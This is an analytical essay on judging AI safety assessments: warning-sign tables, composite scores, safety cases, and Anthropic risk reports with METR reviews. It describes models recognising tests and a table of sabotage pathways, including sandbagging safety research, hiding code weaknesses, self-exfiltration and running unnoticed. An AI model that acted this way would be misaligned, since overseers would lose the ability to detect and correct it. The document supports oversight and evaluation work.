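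Better incident records would help in checking scores against what happens after deployment. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, The Decoder reported. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major companies.

Even with perfect records, checking scores against the worst harms would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that a deployment has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, an assessor would need 299 independent deployment-years without one. Nine companies with one flagship model each would need about 33 years to accumulate these, and the models would change many times in that time. Committees will have to rely on more common events, such as blocked break-outs and successful jailbreaks, and assume that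 these have the same causes as catastrophes.

In the meantime, an assessor can look for signs that a score has stopped tracking the state of the controls.

| Warning sign | Possible reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All behavioural scores rise together, but incidents in use don't fall | The model recognises tests | Vary what the model is told about the test, and compare with real use |
| Scores rise on familiar tests but not on new ones | Training to the test | Use fresh prompts of equal difficulty |
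| Many scores lie just above the pass mark | Developers stop at the line, or repeat tests until they pass | Ask for every attempt, including failures |
| A procedure has a perfect record of completion | Staff fill in the form without following it | Watch the procedure in use |
| Outsiders find incidents before the company does | Weak monitoring | Plant known cases and count how many the company finds |
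| A developer reports no incidents | Good controls, or little searching | Ask which records it searched and how |
| The evidence is older than the current model, tools or users | The score has expired | Repeat the test |

None of these signs proves that a score is wrong. A diligent team can produce a perfect completion record, and better monitoring can cause a sudden rise in reported incidents. A committee that penalised every rise would therefore encourage developers to look less hard for incidents.

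## Writing the judgment so that others can use and challenge it

People outside the committee can spot a mistaken verdict only if the committee wrote down the basis for it. The engineer who has to fix the weakest control needs the same record.

### One number or a dashboard

Index builders have argued for decades about whether to publish a total. The economist Andrew Sharpe, whom the OECD handbook quotes, called the two camps aggregators and non-aggregators. Aggregators think that a single figure can be meaningful and that it attracts the attention of journalists and policymakers. Non-aggregators would publish only a good set of indicators, because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary. A total also makes comparison easy, and a committee with a pass mark needs a total to compare with it.

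Ravallion, who criticized the Human Development Index's exchange rates, made the general case against such totals in *Mashup Indices of Development* (2010). A mashup index is a composite whose designer has little guidance from theory or established practice, and so can set its many parts almost at will. He wanted clearer warnings for users and doubted that such totals add much to the separate components.

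By that definition, the average of System A's five scores is a mashup, because there is no theory of how much good refusal training should make up for weak theft protection. An estimate of the share of attempts that get past three redundant controls is not a mashup, because its formula comes from probability theory and testers can check the answer.

Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi (2009) reached a similar view in their *Report by the Commission on the Measurement of Economic Performance and Social Progress*. They compared a single index of well-being and sustainability to a car with one dial that combines its speed with the fuel left in the tank. The driver needs both figures and can't recover either from the combination. But they acknowledged that large dashboards often don't show which indicators matter most, and lack the headline figure that made national income so influential. They asked statistical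 offices to publish the data others would need to build their own indexes.

Defenders of composites can fairly reply that separate indicators leave out how often problems occur together. Sabina Alkire and James Foster, whose method underlies the UN's Multidimensional Poverty Index, argue that separate rates of poor health, schooling and housing don't show how many people suffer all three at once. Similarly, separate miss rates for three redundant controls on a safety dashboard don't show how many attempts get past all three.

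A committee can publish one figure for each harm pathway, next to the results for each control. If it also adds the figures for misuse and theft into a total, it should state next to the total how bad it judges each of them to be.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that explains why the evidence supports the verdict for a stated use in a stated setting, which a total score or a dashboard does not do. Google DeepMind's framework requires this kind of argument.

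*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example about cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: the system would not help attackers carry out conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Further claims and test results support each one. This is an inability argument, because it relies on what the system can't do. A developer with a more capable model would have to argue that its controls contain the model, or that the model is trustworthy.

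Critics can see from the layout which claims to challenge. Both of the narrower claims have to be true, so a single convincing example of a new kind of attack defeats the whole case, however good the evidence on conventional attacks. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. Barrett and colleagues want people from outside the company to look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

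Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety when a model reaches certain thresholds. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and suggests that third parties should eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

### Calculating confidence in an argument

A safety case usually ends in a plain statement such as "the risk is acceptable", and a decision-maker will want to know how sure its writers are. Barrett and colleagues compare this with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun, and such forecasts have been right 95% of the time. That 95% describes the forecaster's reliability and is separate from the forecast, which may contain its own probability. A developer can therefore make a bold claim, such as "this model poses no cyber risk", with modest confidence,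 or a limited claim, such as "at most 2% of attempts succeed", with more confidence. The limited claim is more useful to a committee because testers can check it.

Engineers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in the parts. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined a dozen of them in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The inventors had mostly supported their methods with an example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that the methods could also give implausible answers. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help approve a critical system.

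Averaging confidence across the steps of an argument is a mistake, just as averaging across controls is, because an argument with four certain steps and one unsupported step would get a confidence of 0.8.

Barrett and colleagues used two methods that avoid this particular error, and applied them to a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of them necessary. One method multiplies the confidence in each component, which assumes that the doubts are independent. The other adds up the doubts and subtracts them from 1, which gives a lower limit however the doubts are related. With 99.3% confidence in every component, the results are

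0.993⁷ = 0.952 and 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951.

So even 95% confidence in this small fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each component. At 98% each, the product drops to 87%. Few experts could tell whether they were 98% or 99.3% sure that, say, a test had brought out everything a model can do. A case with 70 necessary components would need about 99.93% confidence in each to reach the same 95% overall.

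The requirement is less strict if several different arguments support the same claim. Two independent arguments that each justify 90% confidence would together justify 99%, but if both rely on tests that the model recognises as tests, the second adds very little confidence.

Barrett and colleagues suggest getting the starting probabilities from a version of the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, see each other's reasons and revise. Their version uses language models in place of the experts. This makes the procedure easier to repeat and lets outsiders read the reasoning, but it doesn't make the answers accurate. Language models often share errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

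The calculation is still worth doing because the writers have to state their doubts to assign a probability to each component. They can then rank the doubts by how much each one threatens the conclusion, how likely it is to be justified and how much work it would take to resolve. I would trust this ranking much more than the final percentage. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish but thought the process improved the safety case.

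### From eight pathways to "very low"

In several published documents, Anthropic argues from separate harm pathways to an overall verdict. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the pilot, which covers the risk that the company's own models might sabotage its work. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) describes the pilot as a safety case that took six months and required information from hundreds of people.

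Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first full edition, covers four threats. For sabotage, Anthropic describes eight pathways and grades the factors that make each one unlikely.

| Sabotage pathway | Evidence that the model lacks the tendency | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other moderate or strong factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, often and in small ways | strong | weak | |
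| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | moderate | moderate | |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | moderate | moderate | standard security defences |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | strong | moderate | |
| Copying itself out of the company and operating alone | moderate | moderate | high odds of detection, limited stakes |
| Running unnoticed inside the company for a long time | moderate | weak | |
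| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | moderate | moderate | |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | strong | weak | limited access and powers |

Anthropic rates the overall risk from sabotage "very low but not negligible". The table has no column for the risk on each pathway, and Anthropic gives no rule for deriving the overall rating from the grades. A reader can still see that the case is weakest for running unnoticed inside the company, the only pathway with only one moderate factor and one weak one.

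The second column also shows that all eight pathways rely on evidence that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, lacks harmful tendencies. Much of that evidence comes from the same alignment assessment, so if the assessment is wrong, the risk from all eight increases together. Anthropic acknowledges that a change in any one of its main findings could increase the risk substantially. It also lists gaps in its safeguards, including internal uses that no automatic monitor covers and the lack of end-to-end testing of the monitors.

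The other three threats get similar ratings:

- Automated research that speeds up dangerous technology: very low.
- Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons: very low but not negligible.
- Help with new kinds of such weapons: low, with substantial uncertainty.

Anthropic concludes from these that the risk is low for each threat and that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test". The benefits include safety research and advice to governments, but Anthropic does not quantify them or the combined risk. Someone who accepts all four ratings could therefore still reject the cost-benefit conclusion.

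### A formula filled in with words

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August makes the argument about misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself, much more explicit. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains its structure. Anthropic divides the total expected harm into three parts: harm through the eight pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. It then splits the first part by type of misalignment, and for each type

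expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The inputs are words.

| Type of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high, since Anthropic has seen examples | low | low |
| Unknown, in a wide range of situations | very low | no rating | somewhat low |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | low, combined with harm | low, combined with probability | low |

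Multiplying ratings such as "high" and "low" gives no definite answer until someone assigns them numbers. Suppose "high" means 0.9 and "low" means 0.1, with harm measured as a fraction of a full catastrophe. Known misalignment then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. If "low" means 0.01 instead, it contributes 0.00009, a hundred times less. The formula is still useful, because Anthropic has to defend each factor separately and a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest.

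Most of those defences depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence, but the formula doesn't include this claim. The walkthrough calls it the most important claim in the report. Anthropic often argues that a problem is unlikely because nobody has observed it, and this argument works only if somebody would have observed the problem had it existed. The walkthrough also describes the case for leaving out other pathways as unconvincing, and sums up that case as Anthropic having tried its best to think of them.

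In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. That is a sensible reason to raise a rating, but a reader can't tell how much more uncertainty would raise it again. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes another admission from Anthropic, about an unreleased model, that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

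### What reviewers could challenge

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the February verdict of "very low" risk but argues that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests, so the company had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" would have been compatible with a 40% chance.

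Five of the sixteen employees first gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant. METR thought this could push answers in one direction, but it saw no sign of strong pressure. Afterwards, fifteen employees had chosen "unlikely" and one had never answered directly, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement. METR agreed with the verdict because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field.

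METR gave separate grades for the reasoning, the information and its own agreement with each claim. A single grade would have hidden the most useful finding, that a verdict that was probably correct rested on a poor argument. This matters because a company may reuse the argument for its next model, when the conclusion may no longer be true.

A reviewer's access and freedom to publish affect how much weight a favourable review deserves. Anthropic could have vetoed both METR's review of the February report and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was based only on the company's internal version of the August report. It redacted nothing from either. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's and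 would publish its own risk assessments.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separates two questions that a single rating would have merged. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning should come before the danger.

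Reviewers can overlook something that the writers left out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's February assessment had not considered the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. Anthropic later changed its rating of the February risk from very low to low. A written verdict should therefore state what it covers, so that people who know of something missing can point it out. It also helps to say in advance what would change the verdict, as Anthropic did in a section of its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview.

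### A complete verdict

The invented verdict below covers one harm pathway for a hosted model, in which criminals send disguised requests for attack code. Three redundant controls each miss 10% of attempts, and the committee will tolerate 2% getting past all three. The verdict uses the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of each control's misses that comes from a common cause.

| Entry | What the committee writes |
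|---|---|
| Claim | At most 2% of disguised requests for attack code get past refusal training, the misuse classifier and account monitoring. We fixed the 2% before testing began. |
| Decision | Ready on conditions, for up to 500 vetted customers. Not ready for general release. |
| Estimate | 1.07%, if β is 0.1. |
| Assumption it rests on | β is below about 0.195. At 0.2 the estimate is 2.05%, which is over the limit. Nobody has yet run the three controls on the same requests, so 0.1 is a judgment by our engineers. |
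| Weakest control | Account monitoring. It misses no more than the others, but it depends on logs. If they covered only 80% of traffic, it would miss 28%. |
| Dissent | One of five members voted "not ready". The classifier and the model share a base model, and Yang's tests of two AI judges imply a β of about 0.46, which would let 4.6% through. The majority accepts that this is possible and relies on vetting to keep the number of attempts small. |
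| Conditions | Logs cover all traffic. Within 60 days, outside testers run all three controls on 3,000 new disguised requests. We will consider general release only if at most 45 get past all three. |
| Person accountable | R. Halloran, head of deployment, who accepts the residual risk and can withdraw access without asking us. |
| Not covered | Theft of the weights, which has its own verdict, and attackers who adapt their requests until one works. |
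| Events that reopen it | A change to the model, its tools or any of the three controls; a gap in the logs; a confirmed request that got past all three; a failed or late joint test; access for anyone beyond the 500 customers. |

The turning point comes from setting the estimate equal to the limit:

0.1β + (0.1 × (1 − β))³ = 0.02, which gives β ≈ 0.195.

If the written judgment states that the verdict changes at β = 0.195, the dissenter only has to show that β is probably above that value, not that it is 0.46. The majority can't defend the verdict by showing that 0.1 is a common value in other industries. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence visually to executives with little technical background. Here, a chart of the estimate against β, with a line at 2%, would be enough.

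The limit of 45 allows for chance variation. A set of controls with a true rate of 2% getting through would pass the joint test about 3% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1.07% would pass about 99% of the time. The test also replaces the assumed β with a direct measurement of how much gets past all three controls.

Readers can put their own figures into the same formula. For example, if new evidence showed that each control misses 12% of attempts, the verdict would change at a β of about 0.16.
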